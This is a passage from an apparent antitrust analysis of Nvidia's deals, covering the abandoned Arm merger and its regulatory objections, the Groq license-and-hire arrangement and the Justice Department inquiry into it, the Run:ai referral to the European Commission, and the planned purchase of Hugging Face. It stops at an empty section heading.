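Qualcomm, whose position is better known, took its objections to four regulators and argued that Nvidia could make the purchase pay only by restricting access to Arm's technology, according to MacRumors. This was an overstatement, because a buyer might also pay $40 billion for a business that it expects to grow quickly. The CMA took the price as evidence that Arm had good prospects by itself, which weakened Nvidia's claim that Arm needed rescuing. Nvidia said the price could also reflect what the two companies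 would achieve together. Because the price is consistent with all three explanations, it is weak evidence that Nvidia planned to restrict access.

Three chip companies, Broadcom, MediaTek and Marvell, publicly supported the deal in June 2021. Broadcom and Marvell sold Arm-based SmartNICs in competition with Nvidia, so under the theory of foreclosure they should have objected. They had less at stake in server CPUs, where both had already ended or redirected their Arm projects. The CMA noted that the three companies' public comments referred to assurances and safeguards, so they may have been supporting the deal on the terms they hoped to get. The published evidence doesn't show what, if anything, Nvidia had promised them.

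### How the merged company could have harmed its rivals

The simplest form of foreclosure would be to refuse a license. Nvidia replied that Arm's customers had long contracts, some of them perpetual. But a license to a current design doesn't guarantee access to the next one, and several customers had licenses that would expire. One customer told the CMA that Arm had stopped offering perpetual licenses in 2020, and Arm confirmed that it preferred to license for a fixed term or per use.

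The merged company could also have kept selling licenses but made them less valuable. It could have raised royalties, sent its best engineers to help Nvidia first, steered research toward the features Nvidia wanted, or given competitors new designs a few months late. It would have seen competitors' product plans, too. No contract can specify how good an engineer's advice has to be, or which research Arm should fund in five years.

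Higher royalties were probably the smallest risk to Arm's customers. Nvidia pointed out that Arm's royalty was a tiny part of the cost of a CPU, and the customers' own figures also showed that it was small. If the royalty on a $1,000 chip is $30, doubling it raises the cost by 3%. A six-month delay could do far more damage, because a cloud company chooses processors when it builds a data center and may keep them for years.

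Nvidia also claimed that Arm could not single out a competitor, since it sold general-purpose designs and often didn't know what a customer would use them for. Many customers said they did tell Arm how they planned to use its designs. Arm also had a line of designs for cloud servers, called Neoverse, which Amazon had adopted. The merged company could have hurt its data center rivals by delaying Neoverse, without affecting phone makers.

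All this required Arm to have market power, but its share of data center CPUs in 2020 was below 5%. The CMA gave that figure little weight because Arm's share was growing and because the total included Intel and AMD chips, whose designs no cloud company could license. Among licensable CPU designs across all uses, Arm's share was 70% to 80% by value. SoftBank forecast in its annual report that Arm would have over 25% of the data center market in 2028, and the research firm Wikibon predicted over 70% by 2030. Wikibon had also prepared market research for Arm, so its forecast deserves some caution. The case for market power doesn't depend on that forecast, because a company that wanted to design a server CPU in 2021 had almost no alternative to Arm.

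Nvidia argued that the cloud companies were too powerful to mistreat, because they were sophisticated buyers that would switch if Arm's terms got worse. The CMA replied that a customer's bargaining power depends on having a good alternative, which the cloud companies lacked. Even if Amazon had protected itself, that would not have protected a smaller company such as Ampere, which also designed Arm-based server chips.

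### Would foreclosure have been profitable?

If the merged company cut off a rival chip designer, it would lose the royalty on every chip that the rival no longer sold. It would gain Nvidia's profit on each customer that switched to Nvidia instead. Foreclosure pays if

(share of lost customers who switch to Nvidia) × (Nvidia's profit per chip) > (Arm's royalty per chip)

The published report leaves out the actual amounts, but a made-up example shows the trade-off. Suppose Arm earns a $30 royalty on each chip a rival sells, and Nvidia earns $400 on a comparable chip. If the merged company cuts off 100 of the rival's sales, it loses $3,000 in royalties, which it recovers if eight of those 100 customers switch to Nvidia. The CMA based its finding on incentive mainly on this comparison between Arm's small income per chip and the much larger profits from selling finished chips.

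The comparison was convincing for SmartNICs because the main competitors all depended on Arm and several customers saw those competitors' products as alternatives to Nvidia's. Nvidia's share had also risen from below 5% in 2018 to 10–20% in 2020. If 30 of the 100 customers switched, the merged company would gain $12,000 and lose $3,000.

The foreclosure argument was less convincing for server CPUs than for SmartNICs. A customer who could no longer get a good Arm-based processor might buy one from Intel or AMD. Nvidia's Grace was not yet on sale, and Nvidia's customers gave mixed answers about whether it would be an alternative to existing CPUs. If only five of the 100 switched, Nvidia would lose $1,000 by foreclosing. The authority relied on a forecast that Nvidia would become a serious seller of server CPUs. That doesn't make the authority wrong, since a merger is hard to undo once the forecast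 comes true.

Nvidia's best counterargument was that it sold GPUs, which customers use together with CPUs. More competition among CPU makers would make CPUs cheaper and leave customers more money for GPUs. NVIDIA, SoftBank and Arm said in their formal reply to the FTC's lawsuit, *Answer and Defenses of Respondents* (2021), that this was why Nvidia wanted Arm's other customers to succeed. In the example, suppose that losing 100 Arm-based chips also cost Nvidia $5,000 in GPU profits. Then 20 customers would have to switch before foreclosure paid. But a customer who can't get an Arm-based server can usually connect the same GPUs to an x86 server, so the actual loss might be small.

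The argument also doesn't rule out milder tactics. A rival that gets a new design late still pays for the license and a royalty on whatever it sells, so the merged company would lose much less by delaying than by refusing to license. And Nvidia could have encouraged some Arm customers while holding back the few that competed with it most closely. The CMA thought the risk to Arm's wider business was limited, since customers had already invested heavily in Arm and had no better alternative for their software.

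### The link to AI chips

The British report also found that the deal could harm competition in GPUs, although Arm didn't sell any for data centers. It put Nvidia's share of data center GPU sales at more than 90% in each of the previous three years. Nvidia responded by listing competitors, including Amazon's Trainium, Google and Groq. But data center customers named only AMD and Intel as possible alternatives to Nvidia, and several considered even those weak. One respondent, however, called Google's TPU the sole exception to Nvidia's dominance in machine learning.

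The worry was that Nvidia would make Arm-based CPUs work better with its own GPUs than with anyone else's. A customer could still buy AMD's GPU or a startup's AI chip, but the server would run more slowly. Nvidia said it couldn't do this because chips connect through industry standards that aren't part of Arm's designs. The CMA replied that two chips can work together well or badly even when both follow the standard, and that Nvidia already planned to connect Grace through its own faster link, NVLink. Some respondents also complained that Nvidia charged more for GPUs and SmartNICs when customers bought them separately.

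The report explicitly mentioned AI chip startups in this theory, which would apply equally to a cloud company's in-house AI chip that needs a CPU beside it. But this was the most speculative part of the case. Nvidia could already build a better connection between its own products without owning Arm, so the merger would have added only the power to shape Arm's future designs around that connection. The American complaint did not include GPUs among the markets at risk, but European officials shared the concern, according to the law firm WSGR.

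### Why promises of equal access failed

Nvidia argued that the objections were self-interested. It told the CMA that large companies benefited from a weak Arm, because a stronger one would help other firms compete with them, and that smaller companies disliked change. There is some logic in the argument about large companies, since a cloud company with an experienced chip team can do more with Arm's designs than a competitor without one, and so might not want Nvidia to sell everyone a better server CPU. The CMA said it had considered the context of each submission, and pointed to the number of detailed concerns from customers and competitors. A shared motive could explain why many companies objected, but it would not refute the evidence about expiring licenses and missing alternatives.

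Nvidia then offered to keep Arm open to other companies for five years. It would license Arm's technology on the existing terms, give other companies the same access as its own engineers, let their chips work with any product, and protect their confidential information. An independent trustee would monitor these commitments.

The CMA rejected the offer. Five years was too short for an industry where a single product takes years to develop. A promise of fair terms would be hard to check, because competitors could not see each other's contracts. Equal access to finished designs would not stop Nvidia from deciding which designs Arm worked on, and engineers who moved between the two companies would take what they knew with them. The trustee would also depend on complaints from competitors, which might not know they had received a design late or in a worse version.

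British law made rejection easier at this stage because, in a first-phase review, the authority has to find only a realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition, and any remedy has to be clear-cut. The report therefore established that the deal needed a full investigation, not that Nvidia would have foreclosed anyone. *NVIDIA / Arm merger inquiry*, the CMA's official case record, shows that the government ordered the full investigation in November 2021 on both competition and national security grounds.

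### The American lawsuit

On December 2, 2021, the FTC's commissioners voted 4–0 to sue. The FTC alleged harm in three markets: processors for driver-assistance systems in cars, SmartNICs, and Arm-based CPUs for cloud providers. It also alleged that Nvidia would gain access to its competitors' secrets and that Arm would drop innovations that conflicted with Nvidia's interests. Constantine Cannon's *FTC Seeks to Maintain the Neutrality of the Switzerland* quotes the complaint's description of Arm's technology as a "critical input". Skadden's *FTC Sues to Block $40 Billion Nvidia Acquisition of Arm* (2021) notes that the complaint gave no market share data. The FTC relied instead on the claim that competitors had no realistic substitute for Arm.

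Nvidia had already offered the FTC a settlement that went further than its British offer. A separate Arm Licensing Company would have had the sole right to license Arm's CPU designs to outsiders everywhere except China. Firewalls would have kept customers' secrets from Nvidia, and customers would have received new designs at substantially the same time as Nvidia's engineers. In their reply to the lawsuit, Nvidia, SoftBank and Arm complained that the FTC hadn't acknowledged the offer, and they dismissed its case as speculation based on "self-serving objections" from companies that would gain if the deal failed.

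The FTC rejected the settlement, Sisco reported in *Why the FTC Rejected Nvidia’s Antitrust Settlement for $75 Billion Arm Deal*. The deal's price had risen because Nvidia was paying largely in its own shares. The separate licensing company would have dealt with some of the British objections, especially those about confidential information and unequal contracts. It could have offered everyone the same design on the same day, but Nvidia would still have owned Arm's research and decided which designs Arm developed. The FTC was always going to find that hard to accept, because its complaint was partly about lost innovation.

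Nvidia and SoftBank ended the deal in February 2022, six months before the FTC's in-house trial was due to start, so no judge ruled on the foreclosure theory. Input's *Nvidia calls off Arm buyout following FTC block* reports that the companies blamed "significant regulatory challenges". SoftBank could keep $1.25 billion that Nvidia had paid in advance, according to Wccftech's *FTC Crashes NVIDIA’s Party by Suing to Block its $40 Billion Deal*. The FTC said this was the first time in many years that companies had abandoned a vertical merger during litigation.

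### Did the objections decide the outcome?

The agencies could hardly have built this case without the industry's help, because officials don't know how long it takes to move a server chip from Arm to RISC-V or how much a design team tells Arm about its plans. The British findings about alternatives, switching costs and methods of foreclosure rest largely on what customers and competitors said.

The authority gave weight to the complaints because the companies' own documents supported them. Nvidia emphasized control of CPUs, GPUs and SmartNICs together when it described the purchase, and a SoftBank document called the three the "holy trinity" of computing. Arm's internal reports described RISC-V as a distant threat. The authority's finding on incentive was based on Nvidia's own sales forecasts and on royalty figures that Arm's customers confirmed. Some outsiders, including Broadcom and Marvell,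 supported the deal. The authority read their comments but still found that the merger threatened competition in SmartNICs.

The agencies probably used the objections to decide where to look, then found the documents convincing. The cloud companies' contribution is harder to isolate, because Qualcomm and many others were making similar arguments, and Britain had invited comments on the deal in early January 2021, a month before Bloomberg's report. If Google, Microsoft and Amazon had all stayed silent, the agencies would have lost some good evidence about servers, but they would still have had the evidence about cars, SmartNICs and game consoles, and British ministers would still have had their national security concerns.

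### What carries over to a purchase of AMD

Having an in-house chip made a cloud company more vulnerable to Nvidia's proposed purchase of Arm, because Arm supplied part of the chip. If Nvidia bought AMD, an in-house AI chip would instead protect its owner from higher prices.

Suppose that, in the earlier two-cloud example, A designs its own server processor, which lowers its cost per unit to 37, while B buys x86 chips and has a cost of 40. The price is 59, A earns 484 and B earns 361. If Arm's new owner then makes A's processor worse, raising A's cost back to 40, the price rises to 60 and both clouds earn 400. A loses 84 and users lose 40.5 in consumer surplus, while B gains 39. A's objection to the merger would therefore be in its users' interest. By contrast, when Nvidia bought AMD in the earlier example, a cloud that made all its own AI chips gained 84 and users lost.

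Amazon was in A's position in 2021. Microsoft and Google were closer to B's, since Microsoft announced its Arm-based server CPU, Cobalt, only in 2023, and Google announced Axion in 2024. If they objected as reported, they were probably protecting chips they intended to build, or were worried about something else, such as how Nvidia would bundle its products. The Arm case is therefore good evidence that cloud companies will defend an input to their own chips, but weak evidence that they would fight a rise in GPU prices that hurt their competitors more than themselves.

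The case offers some evidence about whether fear of retaliation keeps customers from objecting. Google, Microsoft and Amazon reportedly complained even though they all bought GPUs from Nvidia, which then had more than 90% of the market. But they complained privately, and a late delivery of GPUs in 2021 would have hurt them much less than it would now, so a company that was willing to complain then might be more careful today.

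An agency would also need less help from cloud companies to stop Nvidia from buying AMD. It could rely on the legal presumption against combining two leading competitors, without having to explain how a merged company might delay a design or misuse a secret. The failure of Nvidia's promises in the Arm case may apply more directly to an AMD deal, because a promise to keep developing AMD's chips as vigorously as before would be at least as hard to enforce as a promise to keep Arm's research neutral.

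### Arm after the deal

Nvidia had warned that Arm alone lacked the money to challenge Intel and AMD in servers. When the deal ended, Arm and SoftBank announced plans to sell shares to the public instead and forecast record revenue and profit for the year, which the FTC quoted. Arm listed its shares in 2023. Each of the three big clouds now has its own Arm-based server CPU (Graviton, Cobalt and Axion), so independence doesn't seem to have held Arm back in the cloud.

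However, Arm did not stay neutral. It has launched its own data center processor, the AGI CPU, which competes with companies that license its designs. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *US FTC reportedly launches antitrust probe into Arm* reported that the FTC was investigating whether Arm was restricting rivals' access to its technology. Arm may have done nothing wrong. But the incentive that worried the British authority doesn't depend on Nvidia owning Arm, because any company that earns $30 from licensing a chip and could earn $400 from selling one has some reason to favor its own product.

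Arm has more to lose from foreclosing rivals than Nvidia would have had as its owner. Licensing is Arm's main business, and a server-chip customer it mistreats may also license its designs for phones or cars. Arm also has no dominant GPU to tie its processors to. RISC-V may be a better alternative by now, since the respondent who put it at least five years behind Arm was speaking in 2021. Still, the cloud companies that reportedly fought to keep Nvidia from owning Arm now depend on a supplier that competes with their own chip teams, and there is no merger for an authority to block.

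## Nvidia and Groq, 2025–2026: a rival's technology and staff acquired without a merger filing

On December 24, 2025, Nvidia announced that it would license the technology of Groq, an American startup that made chips for running AI models, and hire its founder and many of its engineers. Nvidia did not buy the company, so it apparently did not have to notify the antitrust agencies or wait for their approval. The deal is the closest Nvidia has come to buying a rival AI chip maker, and cloud companies had no merger review in which to object.

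### A chip built for fast answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor has to read a large part of the billions of numbers that make up the model. A GPU keeps those numbers in separate memory chips beside the processor, and fetching them often takes longer than the arithmetic. GPU owners therefore usually serve many users at once, so that one pass through the memory produces a token for each of them. This lowers the cost of each token but limits how quickly any one user gets an answer.

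Groq's chip, the language processing unit (LPU), stored a model's parameters in memory on the processor itself. This memory is much faster but takes up a lot of room, so the first LPU had only about 230 megabytes of it. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would fill more than 300 chips. Groq's software planned in advance when each chip would pass its results to the next, so that none had to wait. The system answered very quickly but was unsuited to training large models.

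The cost of those answers is harder to establish, because the claims Senator Warren's office cites come from Groq and one of its investors, who both had an interest in making them. Groq claimed on its website that its chips were up to ten times as energy-efficient as GPUs for language models, and the investor said in 2024 that customers found them faster and cheaper than anything from Nvidia.

Groq was a small competitor. Epoch AI's estimates of AI chip sales don't include it. In the British review of the Arm deal, Nvidia had listed Groq as a rival, but its customers had not. In September 2025 investors valued Groq at $6.9 billion.

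Groq may have posed a greater threat to Nvidia than its sales suggested. The senators' letter cites a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI was considering Groq's chips for some of its inference and that the talks ended after Groq's deal with Nvidia. OpenAI later agreed to buy 3 gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia. A customer of that size could have made Groq a serious rival within a few years.

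### What Nvidia paid for

The license is non-exclusive, according to Groq's announcement, so other companies can in principle license the same technology. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, who had earlier helped start Google's TPU project, moved to Nvidia along with Groq's president, Sunny Madra, and other staff. Groq stayed independent under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and kept running GroqCloud, its service for renting out computing on its chips.

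Early press reports valued the deal at about $20 billion, the figure the senators used. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives $17 billion, which matches Nvidia's accounts. The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026) reports that Nvidia paid $13.0 billion at closing and owed another $4.0 billion, including interest, within a year. An Nvidia quarterly filing (2026) lists $2.9 billion in payments for Groq in the six months to July 2026, presumably most of the second installment.

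The other $3 billion remains unexplained. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* suggests that the higher figure may include the value of the hiring arrangement. That would fit accounting rules, which treat pay that depends on an employee staying as wages, not as part of the purchase price. Nvidia may, for example, have given Groq's engineers its own shares in place of Groq shares they had not yet earned. The $20 billion figure may also have been a rough early estimate.

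Nvidia recorded $2.5 billion of the price, about 15%, as developed technology and $14.4 billion as goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer cannot assign to any identifiable asset. Much of the goodwill presumably reflects the engineers and what Nvidia hoped to do with them. Under American accounting rules, goodwill arises only when a company acquires a business, so Nvidia accounted for the deal as the acquisition of a business. Antitrust law uses different tests, so this accounting doesn't prove that the deal was legally a merger, but it makes it harder to present the license and the hiring as two separate, ordinary decisions.

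### What became of Groq

The Next Web reports that Groq lost its founder and senior engineers and has since been raising $650 million to rebuild. Most of Nvidia's money probably went to Groq's shareholders, since a company that had kept $13 billion would be unlikely to need another $650 million.

It is unclear what the rest of Groq is worth. The Next Web's article on the inquiry mentions a valuation of $3.5 billion before the deal, while *Nvidia is in talks with chip designer Rebellions* (Dina, 2026) gives the same figure for after it. The later date fits better with Groq's $6.9 billion valuation in September 2025. If the later date is right, investors value Groq at about half what they did then, so they don't regard it as an empty shell.

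Groq's ability to keep competing with Nvidia depends mainly on whether it can design another good chip. The senators argued that the license is now worth much less to other companies because the people who would have improved the technology work for Nvidia. If AMD took out the same license, it would still lack the team that knows how to develop the design further.

In March 2026, less than three months after the deal, Nvidia announced an inference processor based on Groq's designs. A company that only wanted to get rid of a rival product would not have done this, and Nvidia can probably sell the chip to far more customers than Groq could have reached. But customers lost a separate seller with a reason to undercut Nvidia. OpenAI, for instance, had reportedly been looking for an alternative to Nvidia, and can now get Groq's technology from Nvidia.

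### Why such a deal may need no filing

The Hart–Scott–Rodino Act requires a filing when a company acquires voting shares, control of an unincorporated business, or assets worth more than a threshold ($126.4 million in December 2025). Groq was a corporation, so only the triggers for voting shares and assets are relevant.

Nvidia bought no Groq shares under the deal's published terms. The agencies generally treat an exclusive patent license as the purchase of an asset, because the owner gives up the right to use the patent or license it to anyone else. The owner keeps that right under a non-exclusive license, so the agencies usually don't treat it as a purchase. Hiring doesn't count as one either, however many people move, because a company doesn't own its employees. The part of a $17 billion deal that the filing rules cover can therefore be worth less than the $126.4 million filing threshold.

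This reasoning holds only if Nvidia acquired nothing else of much value. Any equipment, customer contracts or patents it bought outright would count toward the threshold. The senators quote an early press report that Nvidia was getting "all of Groq's assets", which is hard to reconcile with a non-exclusive license. The published terms are too brief to settle the question.

Even if no single part of the deal required a filing, the deal as a whole might have. Under a federal rule, 16 CFR 801.90, the agencies must disregard any arrangement used to avoid filing and look at the substance of the deal. The government would have to prove that the companies structured the deal for that purpose. Nvidia could reply that it didn't want to own GroqCloud because that would have meant competing with its own cloud customers. It could also say that it was in a hurry, but this would be an awkward defense,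 because much of the time it saved was the time a review would have taken.

The fine for failing to file is a little over $53,000 a day. A full year of fines would cost Nvidia about $19 million, roughly 0.1% of what it paid for the deal, so the fine alone would do little to discourage similar deals.

Other laws apply whether or not a filing was due. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions of shares or assets that may substantially lessen competition, and courts have interpreted "assets" broadly. The Sherman Act covers agreements that unreasonably restrain trade and conduct that illegally maintains a monopoly, so the government could use it without proving that Nvidia acquired anything. The Next Web argues that such a case would be difficult because antitrust law generally looks at whether control of a company has changed hands. This is truer of European merger law than of American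 law, since the Clayton Act also covers buying assets from a company that stays in business. The larger difficulty is that the government would have to show what Groq would have become without the deal.

The Next Web also doubts that a license followed by hiring would count as a merger under EU rules. British merger law can cover some of these deals. In 2024 the CMA decided it could review Microsoft's license-and-hire deal with the AI developer Inflection as a merger, and then cleared it.

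### The senators' letter and the Justice Department's inquiry

In their March 2026 letter, Senators Warren and Blumenthal argued that Nvidia dominated the market for training chips but faced more competition in inference, partly from companies like Groq. They expected the deal to raise prices, slow innovation and make it harder for American companies to compete with China. They asked Nvidia why it had taken a license instead of buying Groq, what share of the staff it had hired, and whether other companies could still license the LPU.

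The answers to the last two questions would largely show whether Groq can still compete. The prediction about prices has less support. The letter gives no evidence that Groq ever forced Nvidia to charge less, and while chips are scarce, a small rival that can't supply many has little effect on the price.

The senators also pointed out that Nvidia had done this before. In September 2025 it licensed the technology of Enfabrica, a startup that makes equipment for connecting AI chips. It later used a similar structure with the AI developer Poolside, paying $6 billion for a license and hiring 109 people, according to The Next Web. A series of such deals might help the government argue that Nvidia chose the structure to avoid review, but Nvidia could equally say that it prefers to acquire technology this way.

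On September 9, 2026, the New York Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that the Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the Groq deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. According to Reuters' summary, the department has sent Nvidia a formal request for information and opened the inquiry shortly after the deal was announced in December, so the senators' letter can't have prompted it. An Nvidia spokesperson said the Groq story showed the American system working "to promote innovation, reward entrepreneurs, and benefit consumers". That statement defends the deal's result but doesn't explain why Nvidia structured it as it did.

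Reuters, again citing the Times, added that the department might impose a fine but would probably not require Nvidia to undo the deal. Undoing it would be difficult anyway, because a court could cancel the license but not send the engineers back to Groq. No charge, settlement or decision to close the inquiry is publicly known as of early December 2026.

The FTC's chair said in January 2026 that the agency would look into license-and-hire deals, according to a February letter from Senator Warren's office (2026).

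### Why the cloud companies may have kept quiet

Neither the senators' letters nor the news reports on the inquiry mention any reaction to the Groq deal from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. One might have expected Microsoft to mind the deal, since it depends on Nvidia the most of the three.

Cloud providers may have said nothing at first because there was no merger review, in which officials would have asked for their views. That doesn't explain why they would have stayed silent all year, since the Justice Department opened its inquiry soon after the announcement and could have asked them then, in confidence.

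A complaint also had little chance of changing anything, because Groq's engineers were already leaving by the time the companies heard of the deal. Groq was probably also too small to justify a complaint from any of them. Suppose, in the earlier two-cloud example, that Groq had a 5% chance of growing enough to push the price of chips down from 30 to 24, which would raise each cloud's profit from 400 to 484 and consumer surplus from 800 to 968. Losing that chance reduces each cloud's expected profit by 4.2 and expected consumer surplus by 8.4. A complaint that raised the chance of saving Groq by 10 percentage points would be worth only 0.42 to a cloud, less than the 2 it would have to spend on lawyers and economists, even with no risk of retaliation.

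The same arithmetic suggests that a series of small deals could do real damage without meeting opposition. If Nvidia absorbed ten such startups, and any one of them could have lowered the price, the chance of losing a successful rival would be about 40%. The expected loss would be about 34 for each cloud and 67 for users, but no single deal would have been worth opposing.

Amazon and Google may not have wanted to save Groq, because GroqCloud competes with their cloud businesses and the LPU competes with their in-house chips for inference work. But the deal also gave Nvidia a better inference chip, which could make TPUs and Trainium less attractive. It isn't obvious which effect mattered more to the two companies.

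All three companies have made license-and-hire deals too. The February letter lists Microsoft's with Inflection, for about $650 million, Amazon's with Adept, and Google's with Character.AI and Windsurf. The FTC or the Justice Department has looked into the first three. If the government won a case against Nvidia over the structure of the Groq deal, it could use the same argument against these companies. Microsoft has said publicly that hiring talent is not the same as a merger, so it would find it hard to argue the opposite about Nvidia. This explains the companies' silence about the deal's structure better than their silence about the deal itself, because they could have complained about its effect on chip prices without attacking the structure.

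They may have complained privately. The press reported such complaints about the Arm deal within about five months, while nearly a year has passed since the Groq announcement without similar reports. That is only weak evidence that they didn't complain, because the Arm deal attracted much more attention and more people could have leaked.

The three companies most likely stayed silent because Groq was too small and the deal too far along to be worth a fight, and because their own deals gave them another reason not to object. If so, their silence is weak evidence of how they would react to a bid for AMD. AMD is a listed company with tens of thousands of employees, so Nvidia could hardly absorb it through a license and some job offers. A bid would go through a long formal review, and the cloud companies would have far more to lose. Nvidia would also have more ways to punish a customer that objected,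 especially if there is some truth to the allegation that it has tied chip supply to purchases of Groq processors.

### Talks with Rebellions

In August 2026, Nvidia was in early talks with Rebellions about a technical partnership, an investment or possibly an acquisition, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Dina and based on unnamed sources. Rebellions, a South Korean designer of inference chips founded in 2020, was last valued at about $2.3 billion and has customers in Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United States. Its investors include SK Hynix, Samsung Ventures, Arm and the Korean government.

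A purchase of Rebellions might have needed the South Korean government's approval. The industry ministry could have a say in a foreign takeover if the company's designs count as nationally important technology, as 권 (2026), in *[사이드B] '엔비디아 대항마' 리벨리온, 젠슨 황 손잡나…GPU+NPU 협력 주목*, explained in September. In the United States, purchases of foreign companies with little American business are often exempt from filing, but the Clayton Act can still apply if a deal harms competition there. The Next Web therefore overstates the case when it describes Rebellions as outside the reach of American merger review.

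In November the two companies announced a technical partnership. Rebellions will connect its next chip, the R200, to Nvidia's systems through NVLink Fusion, a program that lets other chip designers use Nvidia's fast chip-to-chip link. According to Nvidia, SK Telecom plans to install the combined systems in its AI data center. The Korea Times' *Nvidia, SKT, Rebellions to jointly establish heterogeneous computing system for AI* (2026) describes the agreement as a memorandum of understanding, which usually commits the parties to much less than a full contract.

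Rebellions thus keeps its engineers and can still sell to anyone, so it is in a much better position to compete than Groq. But a chip bought to work alongside Nvidia's GPUs puts less pressure on Nvidia's prices than one bought to replace them, and Nvidia controls the link between the two. Rebellions may not have to rely on Nvidia alone, because in July the Korean government agreed with AMD to test Korean inference chips alongside AMD's processors.

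## Nvidia, Run:ai and Hugging Face: buying software that rivals also use

Nvidia has also made deals to buy companies whose software helps developers run AI chips or find models to run on them. In December 2024 it completed its purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli startup that helps companies share their GPUs among many projects. In September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face, where developers share AI models. The worry is that Nvidia could make their software work less well with other companies' chips, including the chips its cloud customers design for themselves. Neither deal would remove a competing chip seller, because neither company designs chips.

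### What Run:ai does

A company with 1,000 GPUs rarely keeps them all busy. One team may reserve 200 and leave them idle overnight while another team waits. Run:ai sells GPU orchestration software, which queues jobs and assigns each one to free chips. If such software raised the share of time the chips were busy from 40% to 60%, the company's 1,000 chips would do as much work as 1,500 did before.

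A customer might then buy fewer chips, but each chip would be worth more to it. ARTICLE 19 (2024), a human rights organization, told the European Commission in a submission that Run:ai could make Nvidia's GPUs perform better and reduce the cost of developing AI. Users would welcome both effects, but they would also strengthen Nvidia's lead in the market.

Before the deal, Run:ai supported only Nvidia's GPUs, according to *Summary of Key Developments*, a bulletin from Wilson Sonsini, the startup's law firm. AMD and Google therefore stood to lose only the chance that an independent Run:ai would one day support their chips. The Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Urges European Commission to Investigate Nvidia’s Planned Acquisition of Run:ai* warned that Nvidia might close the software to competing chip suppliers, including Google and Amazon. Other makers of orchestration software faced a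 more immediate risk, because their products had to work with Nvidia's GPUs.

### How the deal reached the European Commission

Nvidia bid about $700 million for Run:ai, but the startup had almost no revenue, so the deal fell below the EU and Italian thresholds for merger review. Italy's competition authority, like those of several other EU countries, can still call in a smaller deal for review if it considers the deal risky. It did so, then asked the European Commission to take over the case under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which lets a country refer a merger that affects trade within the EU and threatens competition on its own territory. The Commission accepted on October 31, 2024, and Nvidia then had to wait for its approval.

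In September 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that the Commission could not accept referrals under the same article from countries that had no power to review the deal themselves. The Commission had relied on such referrals to review the purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer tests, by the gene-sequencing company Illumina. After the ruling, seven national authorities withdrew their requests for a review of Microsoft's deal with Inflection, according to Weil's *Catch me if you can*. The Run:ai deal was the first referral the Commission accepted after the judgment, and no other country joined Italy's request.

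### Why the Commission cleared it

The Commission asked Nvidia's customers whether anyone had pushed them to buy orchestration software and hardware together, for example by offering a discount. It also asked whether a company that sold both would have an advantage, and how the deal would affect them if Nvidia made Run:ai open source. Foo (2024) saw a copy of the questionnaire and reported these questions in *EU watchdog probes potential Nvidia hardware bundling as it scrutinises Run:ai deal*. Nvidia told Foo that it had heard no complaints from customers, partners or competitors.

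On December 20, 2024, the Commission approved the deal without conditions. It considered Nvidia probably dominant in data center GPUs, according to its announcement, reprinted by IEU Monitoring (2024). But it found that Nvidia could not easily make its GPUs incompatible with other orchestration software, because widely used tools already connect the two. Run:ai also had no significant share of its market, and customers could buy similar software elsewhere or write their own.

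According to the announcement, Run:ai's competitors confirmed the point about compatibility. Their evidence is fairly persuasive because they had the most to lose if Nvidia cut them off. The announcement doesn't include customers' answers, so it gives no evidence that cloud companies supported or opposed the purchase.

Nvidia had promised to make Run:ai open source once the reviews were over. In April 2025 it released the product's core scheduler under an open-source license but continued to sell the full platform. Competitors can adapt the scheduler to other chips, though they have to do much of the work themselves.

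### Nvidia's court challenge

Nvidia sued the Commission in January 2025 even though it had won approval for the deal. *Nvidia takes EU antitrust regulators to court for probing AI startup Run:ai* confirms that the case is before the General Court, the EU's second-highest court. The ruling is due on December 16, 2026. Bologa names the European Court of Justice instead, but that court would hear the case only if the losing side appealed.

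Nvidia makes two arguments, summarized in *Case T-15/25* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). First, it argues that Italy's call-in power is too vague and discretionary to support a referral, because a company can't tell in advance whether it needs approval. Second, it argues that Italy acted too late. A country normally has 15 working days to request a referral after it learns of a deal, and Italy made its request in late September, five months after Nvidia announced the purchase. Whether the request was late depends on when Italy had enough information for the 15-day period to begin.

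At a hearing in March 2026, EU judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in in Italy's own courts (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in*). They may think Italian courts should decide the limits of an Italian power, although questions at a hearing are a poor guide to a ruling.

Nvidia will almost certainly keep Run:ai whatever the court decides, so the ruling matters more for future deals. The regulatory news service MLex reported that nine EU countries have call-in powers and another 12 are expected to get them. If Nvidia loses, the Commission can keep reviewing small acquisitions that any of these countries refer. If Nvidia wins, the countries could still examine such deals themselves, but each would normally act only on harm within its own borders.

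Amazon, Google and Microsoft also buy startups with little revenue, so they would benefit from the same limit on the Commission's power. They could therefore dislike Nvidia's purchases and still hope that it wins this case.

### What Hugging Face distributes

Nvidia announced on September 3, 2026, that it would buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. It expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The price is about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of roughly $150 million, so Nvidia must expect the platform to grow quickly or to help its other businesses.

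Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million AI models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. Most of the models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the numbers that make up the model and run it on their own hardware. More than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the platform. The company also publishes free software libraries for loading and running models, and it sells hosting to customers who don't want to manage their own machines.

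Nvidia has a commercial reason to encourage open models. Several of its biggest customers develop closed models and are designing chips to reduce their reliance on Nvidia, as Fortune's *Hugging Face goes from a scrappy startup named after an emoji* (2026) points out. A hospital or manufacturer that runs an open model is unlikely to design its own chip.

Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited by Kelly (2026) in *Nvidia’s Hugging Face acquisition could pose a big threat to hyperscalers*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in the announcement that this time the head of Hugging Face approached him.

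### How an owner could favor its own chips

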